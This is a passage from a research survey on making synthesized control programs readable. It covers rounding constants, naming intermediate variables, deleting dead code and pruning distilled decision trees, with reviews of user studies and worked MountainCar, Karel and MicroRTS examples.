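Peng (2026), in *Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs*, proves a guarantee about return, but it doesn't apply to constants in code. Peng starts with a policy that chooses at random in some states, for example taking a new action 70% of the time and the old one 30%. Rounding turns each of these mixtures into a definite choice, and only a limited number of states may switch to the new action. If *x* is the randomized policy, *y* the rounded one and *J* the return, with later rewards counting for less, then

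$$J(y) \ge J(x) - B.$$

One can calculate *B* from a model of the task before doing any rounding.

The guarantee showed in advance that the rounded policy would beat the old one in 103 of 139 test cases. Calculating the rounded policy's return directly showed this in all 139. The guarantee is especially weak when distant rewards matter a lot, because each changed action affects which states come later. In one set of tests with a discount factor of 0.95, the median bound was 402 times the actual loss. A sharper bound reduced this ratio to about 2, but it is available only once rounding is under way.

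Even if someone extended the guarantee to constants, we would usually learn more from running the rounded program. Peng's proof also needs a complete model with a finite number of states, but position and velocity in MountainCar vary continuously.

Part of Peng's procedure would carry over to code. The procedure adjusts two mixtures at a time until at least one becomes a definite choice, and it compares the returns at the two possible end points. Similarly, someone rounding the MountainCar program could test each constant rounded up and rounded down, keep the better version and move on to the next. That takes 18 tests for nine constants, while testing every combination would take 512.

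### What rounding does for the reader

Rounding should make a program easier to simulate by hand. Multiplying a velocity by 31 is quicker than multiplying it by 30.830, and there are fewer digits to miscopy. Rounding probably does less to help a reader understand the program, because a reader of the rounded MountainCar program still has to subtract one score from another to see the strategy.

The reader studies of controllers don't settle how large either effect is, because neither Bashir and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues varied the number of digits in a program. Researchers could test this by giving one group the original MountainCar program and another the version with 11 digits, then asking both groups to state the program's action in several states and describe its strategy. The two versions have the same structure and number of lines, so this would be one of the easier design choices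 to isolate. The researchers would only need to pick states where both programs take the same action.

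## Do named intermediate variables help the reader?

Named intermediate variables probably help people understand what a difficult expression is for, as long as the names are accurate. They do little for expressions people already find easy, and they may slow down someone who only wants to work out one output. The evidence comes from studies of ordinary Python functions and sets of rules. No study seems to have tested how changing the names in control programs affects readers.

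Names can supply meaning, which rounding can't. In Verma and colleagues' car-racing program with the repeated formula, two names would reveal the plan:

```
on_centre_line = -0.001 < track_position < 0.001
target_speed = 0.44 if on_centre_line else 0.40
```

The formula then needs to appear only once, with `target_speed` in place of the constant.

### Six Python functions

Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, ran the most direct test. They wrote each of six short functions in three ways. One function computes the variance of a list of numbers, which is their average squared distance from the mean. With the list renamed `data` and each number in it `v`, the single expression looks like this:

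```
def foo(data):
    return sum((v - (sum(data) / len(data)))**2 for v in data) / len(data)
```

They then split up the expression but gave the parts meaningless names:

```
def foo(data):
    tmp1 = len(data)
    tmp2 = sum(data) / tmp1
    return sum((v - tmp2)**2 for v in data) / tmp1
```

The last version has the same structure with meaningful names:

```
def foo(data):
    n = len(data)
    mean = sum(data) / n
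    return sum((v - mean)**2 for v in data) / n
```

The `tmp` version is a control. It has as many lines as the version with good names, so if people do better with `mean` than with `tmp2`, the number of lines can't be the reason.

Every function was named `foo`, and participants had to suggest a better name. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of each function. The researchers accepted names that showed the participant understood the main idea, so "standard deviation" counted as correct for the variance. Of the 113 people who answered at least one question, 93 answered all six, and 58% had worked as programmers for three years or more.

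The table compares the single expression with the version that has meaningful names. The times cover correct answers only.

| What the function does | Correct with single expression | Change with good names | Median time with single expression | Change with good names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts a list | 94.7% | −0.8 points | 51 s | +10 s |
| Checks for a prime | 85.7% | +1.1 | 41 s | −6 s |
| Computes the variance | 64.7% | +3.0 | 81 s | −17 s |
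| Checks for and sums an arithmetic series | 52.8% | +4.4 | 102 s | −7 s |
| Checks whether two lines are parallel | 61.1% | +12.7 | 123 s | −27 s |
| Checks for a right-angled triangle | 31.0% | +41.8 | 123 s | −44 s |

Good names more than doubled the share of correct answers for the triangle function, from 31.0% to 72.8%. None of the other five functions showed a statistically significant gain in correct answers on its own. A test that pooled all six functions also favoured good names (p = 0.002), but mostly because of the triangle function.

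The experiment was too small to detect modest effects. On average, about 33 people named each version of a function, so the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 12 points. The gain of 12.7 points for parallel lines could easily be due to chance, and so could the smaller changes.

Cates and colleagues conclude that names help most when the code is hard to begin with. Chance exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because if the people who saw a function as a single expression happened to be less skilled, the function looks harder and the gain from names looks bigger. But a gain of 42 points is too large to explain this way.

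Splitting an expression into poorly named parts had mixed results. For the arithmetic series and the parallel lines, people did slightly worse with `tmp1` and `tmp2` than with the single expression. For the triangle, they did better, though not as well as with good names. A tool that splits long expressions automatically and numbers the parts could therefore make a controller harder to understand.

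An accurately named variable can still be unnecessary. In the sorting function, `isGreater` stored the result of one comparison, and the next line only tested it. Cates and colleagues later decided that most programmers wouldn't have included the variable. A controller that stores `velocity > 0` as `is_velocity_positive` would have the same problem.

### Rule sets in which names slowed people down

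In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report a result that seems to contradict this. They tested sets of rules that recommend meals or medicines to aliens. One rule might offer dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if the alien is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Some versions wrote the whole condition in the rule, while others named part of it on a separate line and used that name in the rules.

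Participants worked out what a rule set would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether changing one fact would make a given recommendation right or wrong. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments but kept only 52 to 70 in each, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already handle this kind of logic.

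The next table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly. An asterisk marks effects that were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of leaving them in the rules | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s* |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 s | 1.6 s* |
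| One more appearance of a relevant fact | 1.9 s* | 0.9 s* |

A "concept" here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, with or without a name. Each concept added about as much time as five extra lines. Going from one concept to five would add about 24 seconds, and going from two lines to ten about 9. The smaller effect of length was significant only for medicines according to the printed p-values, although the paper's text attributes it to meals.

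Names made people 8 to 13 seconds slower. Lage, Chen and colleagues had predicted that names would save time, as they report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer account of the same experiments. Each definition took up a line, so the named versions were three lines longer on average. At about 1.1 seconds per line, the extra lines would account for only 3 or 4 seconds of the slowdown.

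Names may have made people slightly more accurate. In both domains, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth lower without names, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first, so working without names probably slowed them down more than it caused mistakes. Participants rated the versions without names as easier to use, and this difference was statistically significant for medicines.

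### Why the two experiments disagree

Familiarity is probably part of the explanation. Programmers already know what a mean is, so the name `mean` lets them replace a calculation with a familiar idea. Lage and colleagues invented alien tastes and illnesses so that participants couldn't use outside knowledge, which meant they had to look up what each name stood for. Readers also had to look up the `tmp` names in the Python functions, and in most cases those names didn't help either. An earlier study of logic programs, which Lage and colleagues cite, also found that familiar concepts sometimes saved time.

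The names in a controller can be familiar or unfamiliar to the reader. Nearly everyone knows `velocity`, and control engineers know `deadzone`, but "feature 12" in Qian and colleagues' tree for Ms. Pac-Man is as unfamiliar as anything in the alien rules.

How often a name recurs explains less. Each name that Lage and colleagues tested appeared twice in the rules. In the variance function, `n` also appears twice after its definition and `mean` only once, so the Python names were not reused more often. Reading a definition is presumably worth the effort if the name appears many times, and Lage and colleagues suggest testing this.

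The two experiments also gave participants different tasks. Finding a name for `foo` requires understanding what the code is for, and someone who sees `mean` beside a squared difference may recognize the variance without working through the rest. In the questions about aliens, participants had to work out the output for one case, and Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that answering required the definition of every concept. For someone tracing a single case, a name adds the step of looking up its definition on another line.

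If this is right, names should improve readability more than simulatability. An engineer who wants to know what a Pong controller is meant to do can read the name `predicted_ball_y` without reading the formula behind it, but someone who has to calculate the paddle's next move needs the formula. Asking readers both kinds of question about the same controller, with and without names, would show whether the task or the familiarity of the names matters more.

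Named intermediate variables may also help readers more with arithmetic than with logic. A person who works out a variance by hand has to calculate the mean and write it down first, so a program that names the mean follows the same steps. A reader can check a condition such as "rainy and grumpy" at a glance.

### Choosing what to name

A search algorithm that writes a formula usually provides no names, so someone has to decide which parts are worth naming. In the MountainCar program, `y0` is the score for accelerating left. Calling it `left_score` links it to an action, but its value still means nothing on its own. The left score minus the right score is more useful to name, because the controller prefers left to right when the difference is positive. However, a person has to do some algebra to get an expression for that difference before naming it.

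Clear input names may help the reader more than named intermediate variables. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, gave nine professional developers six functions from widely used Java libraries. Some developers saw the original variable names throughout. Others started with single letters, and the researchers then revealed the names of the inputs and of the variables inside the function, in random order. In 79% of cases, developers found the input names more useful. One possible reason is that a reader can see how the code computes an internal variable but has no such clue for an input. In the MountainCar program, naming the inputs would mean replacing `s[0]` with `position` and `s[1]` with `velocity`.

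Full words make better variable names than abbreviations. *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2017) reports that 72 professional developers found mistakes in 15-line pieces of code 19% faster when the names were words than when they were letters or abbreviations. There was no significant difference between letters and abbreviations, so shortening `velocity` to `vlc` might lose most of the benefit.

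Programmers who move an expression into a new variable sometimes name it after its data type, according to *Recommending Variable Names for Extract Local Variable Refactorings* (2025). Such a name would be almost useless in a controller, where nearly every value is a number.

### Letting software find and name the parts

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, automated both decisions. Their system works on many tasks at once and builds a library of functions that later programs can use. It repeats three steps:

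1. A language model and a systematic search write programs for the tasks.
2. A compression algorithm called Stitch looks for code that recurs in the successful programs and turns it into functions with numbers for names, such as `fn_42`.
3. A language model sees each function with examples of its use, then writes a name and a short description.

The next round of synthesis can use the new functions. In one set of tasks, which involved editing text, the programs often needed to match any vowel:

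```
(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))
```

Stitch turned this into `fn_42`, and the language model called it `vowel_regex`. A consonant then became `(not vowel_regex)`.

Stitch chooses the function *f* that minimizes

$$|f| + \sum_{\pi}|\text{rewrite}(\pi)|,$$

which is the length of the new function plus the total length of all the programs π after they use it. Counting each letter and each `or` as one symbol, the vowel expression has 9. If it occurs ten times, it takes up 90 symbols. Defining it once and using a one-symbol name ten times takes 19.

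More generally, an expression with *s* symbols that occurs *k* times takes *sk* symbols without a name and *s* + *k* with one. The saving is

$$sk - s - k = (s-1)(k-1) - 1,$$

which is never positive when *k* is 1. By this count, compression would name neither variable in the variance function. The formula for the mean occurs only once, and replacing the two copies of `len(data)` would save nothing. Stitch would notice the mean if many programs in the collection used it. It looks for repetition, which often points to a useful idea, but it can't recognize an idea that a controller uses once.

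The names affected synthesis considerably in one domain, but their effect in the others was unclear. The table shows the share of new tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| What the system used | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and library with numbered functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
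| Language model and library with names and descriptions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Full LILO system | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

Numbered functions made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. For text editing, the average fell by 22.9 points. The paper's text gives 30.6, which is the difference between the best runs. Names and descriptions recovered 9.7 points for text editing, 2.3 for questions about scenes and none for drawing. The 2.3-point gain is well within the variation between runs.

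Even with names, the language model did no better with the library than without it. The full system did better because it also ran a systematic search. It had a clear lead over the same search without a library only in drawing, and even that lead is uncertain because the drawing results had a standard deviation of 22 points between runs.

None of these tasks involves control, and the models were Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. A current model might have less trouble with `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues judged the readability of the names by inspection and found mistakes. Two functions that draw polygons got names that described their loops instead of the shapes. The description of one also said that the sides double in length, when they stay the same, because the model had carried over an idea from an earlier function. These mistakes may be one reason names didn't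 help with drawing.

### When names mislead

A misleading name can be worse than a meaningless one. Avidan and Feitelson's study wasn't designed to test bad names, but two of its six functions contained names that misled developers. One function replaces individual characters in a text, and its inputs include `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Of the four developers who saw these names from the start, two wrongly concluded that the function replaces one whole piece of text with another. All the developers who started with single-letter names eventually understood it correctly.

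Another function shortens a text by replacing its middle. It stores a length in a variable called `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string". One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who saw single-letter names succeeded. With so few people, the difference may be partly due to chance, but the developers' comments show that the names confused them.

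In the same study, good names helped developers understand code much faster. They understood a function that reverses part of a list in 2.5 to 8 minutes with the original names, compared with 7 to 19 minutes when they started with letters in place of those names. The original names also significantly reduced the time for two other functions.

More recent studies test names generated by software, mostly for decompiled code. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code, but it can't recover most of the original names. A controller found by search poses a similar problem because it never had names.

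Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, tested 40 people with experience of analysing decompiled code. Participants answered questions about four functions, some of which had variable names and data types suggested by a machine-learning tool called DIRTY. The suggestions did not significantly affect accuracy or time. Participants took an average of 26 seconds longer with the suggestions (standard error 17 seconds), but they preferred DIRTY's variable names to the decompiler's.

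In one function, DIRTY suggested sensible names but swapped two of them, so the name for a comparison function went to the wrong input. Almost everyone who saw the plain code could match the inputs to their purposes, but nearly half of those who saw the swapped names got it wrong. By their own explanations, the people who got it wrong relied on the names, while those who got it right looked at how the code used each input. Checking each name against the code avoids the mistake but uses up much of the time the name should save.

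Larger language models are better at naming, particularly when the code implements a well-known algorithm. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts analyse two programs, one with help from a language model and one without. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the 13 functions that implement well-known algorithms, the models' names were right 85% of the time and people's 66%. For the other 37, the models' names were right 57% of the time and people's 65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

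This suggests that a language model would recognize a PID controller more reliably than an unusual formula found by search. Roughly four in ten names might be wrong for the unusual formula, where the reader most needs help. Models have improved since those tests, and a model that writes the controller itself has the advantage of starting from the intended design. But it can still make mistakes, such as the wrong number of ticks given in a comment in Ahmed and colleagues' Pong controller.

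Basque and colleagues also found that people who added more names, comments and data types by hand understood the programs better. They found no such relationship for the number added by language models. This doesn't show that model-written names are useless, because understanding a program makes it easier to name its parts. Still, people may learn something from working out a name that they wouldn't learn from reading one. Novices understood about twice as much per minute with a language model, but they also had summaries and a chat window, so the names may have contributed little to the improvement.

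Model-written names are hard to check by eye because they nearly always look plausible. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) had a language model rewrite decompiled code. Another model rated all the results as highly readable, so readers couldn't use the ratings to tell good reconstructions from bad ones. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) describes a large experiment in which a language model repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. The paper reports that the new variable names in a sample were meaningful, but it didn't measure whether people found the code easier to read.

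The choice of model also affects how many names change. *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names* (2025) asked four models to improve 496 function names from scientific code. Gemini kept most of the originals, while LLaMA changed many more.

Asking another language model to check the names may not be enough. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that models understand code less well when names are confusing or missing, so a wrong name could mislead both a person and the model checking it.

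For controllers, a simulator offers a better check on some names. For example, one can record `predicted_ball_y` during play and compare it with the ball's actual height five ticks later. If the two rarely match, either the name is wrong or the prediction is poor, and the reader should know in either case. This works for names that describe something measurable, but it can't show whether `deadzone` is a good name for a margin within which the paddle stays still.

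### What names cost

Moving an expression into a named variable leaves the controller's return unchanged if the expression is pure, which means that it only computes a value from its inputs and changes nothing else. The inputs must also stay the same between the definition and the use. Suppose a Python version of Karel stores a perception before a loop:

```
clear = front_is_clear()
while clear:
    move()
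```

The robot checks the way ahead only once, so it will keep trying to move after it reaches a wall. The original loop, `while front_is_clear(): move()`, checks before every step.

Moving an expression out of an `if` can also introduce an error. In `if d > 0 and x / d > 1`, the program divides only when `d` is positive. If a line above the test defines `ratio = x / d`, the program crashes whenever `d` is zero.

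Naming part of a sum can regroup it, which can change the last digits of the result. Python calculates `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` from left to right and gets 0.6000000000000001. If someone names `0.2 + 0.3` and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.6. This hardly ever matters, but a tiny change could alter an action near a hard limit. An excess of 0.000015 mm was enough to stall Siboni and colleagues' steel-rolling controller. Running the old and new versions on the same recorded states would catch most of these mistakes.

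Naming an intermediate value can make a program faster. The single-expression variance function recalculates the mean for every number in the list. For a list of 1,000 numbers, that takes about a million additions, while the version with `mean` takes about 2,000. The named version is longer, with four lines instead of two.

A length penalty can therefore discourage the names that help readers. If each line lowers the return by 1 point, a search will choose the single expression over the named variance function, because the single expression does the same job in two fewer lines. Cates and colleagues criticize an automatic method called Spartanization for the same reason. It reduces the number of characters and variables in a program, partly by folding intermediate variables back into the kind of long expression that gave people trouble in the triangle function.

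When a search produces a program without names, the simplest solution is to apply the penalty during the search and add names afterwards. A language model adds names as it writes, so a penalty on lines also penalizes named variables. The penalty could instead count each distinct calculation once, whether or not it has a name. `sum(data) / len(data)` would then add the same penalty on its own line as inside a longer expression, and repeating it would add nothing. A long chain of unnecessary calculations would still increase the penalty.

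But naming variables freely can clutter a program. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people needed time to process each concept and took longer when the concepts had names. A designer might let the language model name whatever it likes during the search, then remove names that are trivial or that readers don't recognize.

A library like LILO's affects more than the text, because it gives the synthesizer new building blocks. If a library turned the four actions in Karel's StairClimber loop into one called `stepDiagonally`, the whole program would be

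```
while noMarkersPresent: stepDiagonally
```

Karel has ten conditions and would now have six actions, so this is one of only 60 programs with a single action in a `while` loop, compared with 6,250 four-action loops in the original language. But the sixth action also raises the number of four-action loops to 12,960, so the search may take about twice as long for a task where `stepDiagonally` is useless.

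The name also matters. `climbStair` would sound better, but it would be wrong whenever the robot starts facing the wrong way. A reader who trusted it would miss the one condition that determines whether the program works.

Grand and colleagues measured the effect of the building blocks separately from the names by running a systematic search that ignores names. The search solved 22% of the text-editing tasks, 29% of the scene questions and 1% of the drawing tasks with the original language, and 64%, 93% and 41% with LILO's library. The library came from similar tasks, which is the best case for this method. Someone who needs one controller for one plant has no collection of similar programs to compress and would have to find the useful parts another way.

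## What can be deleted from a finished program without changing what it does?

Deleting code doesn't change a program's return if the code never affects an action. Such code might be a branch that no state can reach, a condition that leads to the same action whether it is true or false, or arithmetic that cancels out. Confirming that code has no effect is harder. Sometimes the program's text is enough to prove it. In other cases the proof also needs facts about the task, and often there is no proof, only test runs in which the code did nothing.

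### Branches that the text rules out

The FourCorners program that Bashir and colleagues showed to readers starts with these two lines and puts all its other commands inside the loop:

```
if leftIsClear:
    while leftIsClear:
```

The `while` makes the same check as the `if`, so deleting the `if` leaves the same behaviour in 11 lines instead of 12.

A simplifier shortens a program with rewrite rules, each of which replaces one pattern of code with a shorter equivalent. *Synthesizing Customized Planners from Specifications* (1998) describes a system that writes planning programs and simplifies them this way. For example, it replaces "if true then P else Q" with P. The system applies its rules until none fits.

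A simplifier can delete more if it keeps track of which tests have already succeeded or failed on the way to each line. Take this fragment:

```
if speed > 5:
    if speed > 3: brake
    else: coast
else: accelerate
```

The program reaches the second test only when the speed is above 5, so that test always succeeds. The simplifier replaces it with `true`, and the rule above then leaves only `brake`. When the tests involve several quantities, a constraint solver can check whether any numbers satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch. If none do, the program can never reach that branch.

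Some tests run but make no difference, because both of their leaves have the same action. Tree learners often produce such pairs. Suppose a leaf covers 100 recorded states, and the network that the tree imitates went right in 70 of them and left in 30. A new test might split these into a group of 42 states, 40 of them rights, and a group of 58 states, 30 of them rights. The split counts as an improvement because the first group is nearly uniform, but right is still the majority action in both, so the tree goes right either way. A single leaf can replace the test and its two leaves. It makes sense to start at the bottom of the tree, since the new leaf may match its neighbour and allow another merge. This would remove the three useless speed tests in the Flappy Bird controller of Ahmed and colleagues.

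Lists of rules need more care, because each rule also keeps states away from the rules below it:

```
if a: left
elif b: right
else: left
```

The first rule has the same action as the default, but deleting it would make the program go right whenever *a* and *b* are both true. Among rules with the default's action, only the one directly above the default is always safe to delete.

### Arithmetic that cancels out

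Only the differences between the three scores affect the action in the MountainCar program that Kohler and colleagues print, so one can subtract the score for accelerating left from all three. That score becomes 0, and the other two become

```
nothing = -1.205 - 1.174*position + 53.422*velocity
right   = -0.521 - 1.732*position + 39.067*velocity
```

The program now has six constants instead of nine and needs four multiplications instead of six. For a car at rest at −0.5, the scores are 0 for accelerating left, about −0.62 for doing nothing and about 0.35 for accelerating right, so the car still accelerates right. The strategy is also easier to see, because the car accelerates left exactly when neither of the two remaining scores is positive.

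With *k* actions and *n* inputs, the subtraction reduces the number of constants from *k*(*n* + 1) to (*k* − 1)(*n* + 1). This halves the number of constants when there are two actions, but reduces it by only about 6% when there are 18.

An ordinary algebra tool would miss this simplification because it replaces each formula with an equal one. Here two of the scores change and the third disappears, and only the winner stays the same. The tool would need an extra rule that allows subtracting the same amount from every score in a comparison.

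Redundant constants within a formula are a known problem in symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit data. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) gives the example *p*₁*x* + *p*₂*x*, which has two constants where one would do. *Reducing Overparameterization of Symbolic Regression Models with Equality Saturation* (de França and Kronberger, 2023) reports that formulas with too many constants are often harder to interpret and that genetic programming is prone to producing them.

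Applying one rewrite rule can block another. If a simplifier starts with 2*x*/2 and first turns 2*x* into *x* + *x*, it gets (*x* + *x*)/2 and can no longer cancel the 2s. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every version in an equality graph, which groups equal expressions such as 2*x* and *x* + *x*. It applies all the rules to everything in the graph and can then pick out the shortest version. *rEGGression* (2025) explains that some rules would keep adding new versions forever, so the process often has to stop at a time limit. The result may then not be the shortest possible.

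*Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes an earlier test in which equality saturation removed almost every redundant constant from formulas produced by popular symbolic-regression programs. SymPy, a widely used algebra library, sometimes added more. These formulas weren't controllers, and no one seems to have published how much exact simplification shrinks a control program.

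### Code that the task makes useless

With some of the lines joined, Bashir and colleagues' 14-line program for TopOff reads:

```
move
repeat 10:
    if markersPresent:
        while rightIsClear: move; move
        putMarker
        while not leftIsClear: turnLeft; move; turnLeft; move; turnRight
    move
```

The robot starts in the bottom-left corner of the grid, and all the markers are in the bottom row. If it starts facing right, it has a wall on its right and open space on its left all the way along the row. Neither inner loop ever runs, so five lines are enough:

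```
move
repeat 10:
    if markersPresent:
        putMarker
    move
```

The program's text alone doesn't justify deleting the other nine lines. If the robot found a marker in the middle of the grid, the first inner loop would send it towards the far wall before it put anything down. Someone who shortens the program should add a comment stating the assumption that this won't happen, in case someone else reuses the program for a different task.

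The "conservative" branch in the best steel-rolling controller of Siboni and colleagues can also be deleted only if certain states never occur. An earlier line handles every case in which some thickness remains and the mill can remove it in one pass. The branch could still run if the slab were already at or below its target thickness, but the episode ends when the slab reaches the target, so the controller never has to act in those states.

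Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, wrote this controller, the best result of 52 search runs. The search rewarded only the return, so nothing discouraged dead code. Newer models may leave less of it.

Before deleting dead code, it helps to ask why it is dead. An engineer who wants to split the last reduction into two passes should repair the conditions so that the branch can run, because deleting the branch would make the missing precaution harder to notice.

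Published programs may be tidier than what synthesizers write. Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, print an 11-line MicroRTS strategy that they lightly edited for readability, but they don't report how much shorter the editing made it.

### Code that did not run in the tests

Unless someone can prove that a branch is unreachable, the fact that it never ran in tests is only weak evidence that it can be deleted. Karel's Maze program turns left only when the ways to the right and ahead are both blocked. If it were tested only in mazes whose corridors bend to the right, the `turnLeft` command would never run, and a tool that deletes unexecuted lines would remove it. The robot would then walk into the wall at the first left-hand bend and stay there.

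Running more tests makes such a mistake less likely, but a rare branch can still go many episodes without running. A branch that runs in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of not running in any of 100 independent episodes, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The branch may matter most in those rare episodes, for instance if it recovers from a skid. The calculation also assumes that future episodes will resemble the tests.

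Deletions that look safe on paper need testing too. Mariño, Moraes and colleagues (2021), in *Programmatic Strategies for Real-Time Strategy Games*, describe a MicroRTS program that does roughly this:

```
for each unit u:
    if an enemy is near: attack it
    else: harvest
    train a Worker
    harvest
```

When the researchers deleted the last line, the program's win rate against a script by a professional programmer fell from 50% to 0%, even though the line should be useless by the rules of the language, because every unit already has an order by then. They found that the game sometimes fails to find a path for a unit, which then stands idle despite its order. The extra `harvest` sends it towards the resources and may clear the way for others. Since neither script seems to involve chance, 50% probably means that the program won from one side of the map and lost from the other, so the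 line may have changed the result of only one match-up.

Mariño and colleagues also built Lasi, a tool that shrinks the DSL before the search begins. It removes every condition that was always true or always false in one recorded game, because a program could have played that game without it. This assumes that the condition won't matter in future states either. Lasi also tries to keep as few commands as possible while still covering the recorded actions. Programs written in the reduced languages won 68.6% of their matches on average across four maps, compared with 54.7% for programs written in the full language.

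In that case the risk was worth taking because the search had fewer useless programs to try. Deleting unexecuted lines from a finished program has no such benefit, since the search is already over. A safer option is to hide these lines from the reader, keep them in the running controller, and raise an alert if one of them ever runs.

Automatic checks can help, but they can be wrong. Siboni and colleagues tested their best controller on 207 inputs, mostly random, and it passed every test, even though it breaks one of their rules about how the reduction should depend on the slab's thickness. An early version of their proof tool reported that 63 controllers, including this one, obeyed the rule. The proofs were invalid because the tool couldn't translate some of the code and used out-of-date values in its place. A tool with the same fault could wrongly report that a working branch is dead.

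### Do readers benefit?

The MicroRTS programs in Bashir and colleagues' study provide the closest evidence on how useless code affects readers, but the researchers added that code themselves rather than removing code a synthesizer had left behind.

| Program | Rating without padding (1 to 5) | Rating with padding | Right video without padding | Right video with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.90 | 3.40 | 56% | 49% |
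| Second | 3.90 | 3.19 | 59% | 40% |

The drops in ratings were statistically significant, but the drops in video answers were not. The second program's 19-point fall would be serious if real, but the study may have been too small to confirm it.

Readers probably saw about 12 lines of useless padding, which roughly doubled each program, though the paper isn't entirely clear about the amount. The researchers prepared a shorter kind of padding, about 10 lines long, and a longer kind of about 35. According to the paper's text, readers got the longer kind, but the printed programs grow only from 11 lines to 23, and the added blocks closely resemble the shorter kind.

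Bashir and colleagues also tested both amounts of padding with LINT, their score for how well a language model can rebuild a program from a description. They used 20 MicroRTS programs and five Karel programs. Each score is the share of states in which the rebuilt program took the same action as the original.

| Language | Lines added | No padding | Shorter padding | Longer padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
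| MicroRTS | 10 or 35 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Karel | 2–3 or 5–6 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

All the differences within each row were significant. In Karel, two or three useless lines cut the average score by almost half. But LINT matches people's answers only weakly, so this is weaker evidence than the ratings.

It is hard to be sure that code is useless, even when it is meant as padding. As printed, the longer MicroRTS padding includes a command for every unit to train Heavy soldiers. Most units can't do this, but a Barracks can, so the line could change how some programs play.

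Useless code from a synthesizer may confuse people more or less than this padding does. Much of the padding gives units orders they can't carry out, such as telling Workers to train soldiers, so a reader who remembers the rules can skip it. But to dismiss the two loops in TopOff, a reader has to picture where the walls are. Researchers could test this directly by showing one group the 14-line program and another the five-line version.

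*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports a newer experiment that removed details from explanations of single decisions rather than from whole programs. The experiment used answer-set programs, which are sets of logical rules from which a solver works out conclusions, to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For example, one rule gave a flower a scent if it had spiky leaves, needed water and had a head larger than its leaves.

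The researchers shortened the explanations in two ways. Removal dropped any detail that made no difference in the chosen set of examples, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. Clustering joined details that led to the same conclusion, for example by replacing the flower's actual habitat with "water or mud."

The analysis covered 99 people recruited online, although the reported group sizes add up to 97. Each person saw explanations that were full (19 people), clustered (19), stripped of details (15), or both clustered and stripped of details (44). For each kind of plant, participants studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without explanations.

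People who saw clustered explanations classified the new plants more accurately than people who saw full ones (*p* = 0.009), and so did people whose explanations had both clustering and removal (*p* = 0.016). Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The group with both changes answered faster than the group with full explanations (*p* = 0.018) and the group with clustering alone (*p* = 0.017). The second comparison suggests that removal saves time, since those two groups differed only in removal. But the group with removal alone was not significantly faster than the group with full explanations, perhaps because only 15 people were in the removal group. Neither change significantly affected how confident people felt.

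These results suggest that deleting irrelevant conditions from a control program may save readers time without improving their understanding much. The results also depend on what counts as irrelevant. Saribatur and colleagues required the shortened rules to give the same answers as the originals only for the plants in their chosen set. If a flower outside that set had smooth leaves and a large head and needed water, the shortened rule would give it a scent, but the original would not.

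## How far can a finished decision tree be pruned before control suffers?

Pruning can often remove most of a distilled tree in a simple task before the return falls much. In a harder task, the safe amount depends on which parts are removed, and the best evidence so far is too noisy to identify a safe size. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) took a 1,024-leaf tree that lands a simulated spacecraft and pruned it to 32 leaves. The 32-leaf tree kept 87% of the return, but several larger intermediate trees did worse. Unlike removing dead code, this kind of pruning changes what the controller does in some states.

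Distilled trees can be far too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports about 1,801 leaves per agent at a maximum depth of 15, and about 4,201 at a depth of 20. Many of these leaves may be unnecessary. Ringer and Tokic's MountainCar tree grew to as many as 340 leaves, although a single test of the car's velocity is enough to rock the car up the hill. The tree copies every variation in the network's behaviour, whether or not the task needs it.

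### What distillation loses before any pruning

Ringer and Tokic took networks that other people had trained, recorded the networks' actions in many states, and fitted a tree of at most 1,024 leaves to the records. The table gives average returns ± standard deviations.

| Task | Network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
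| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
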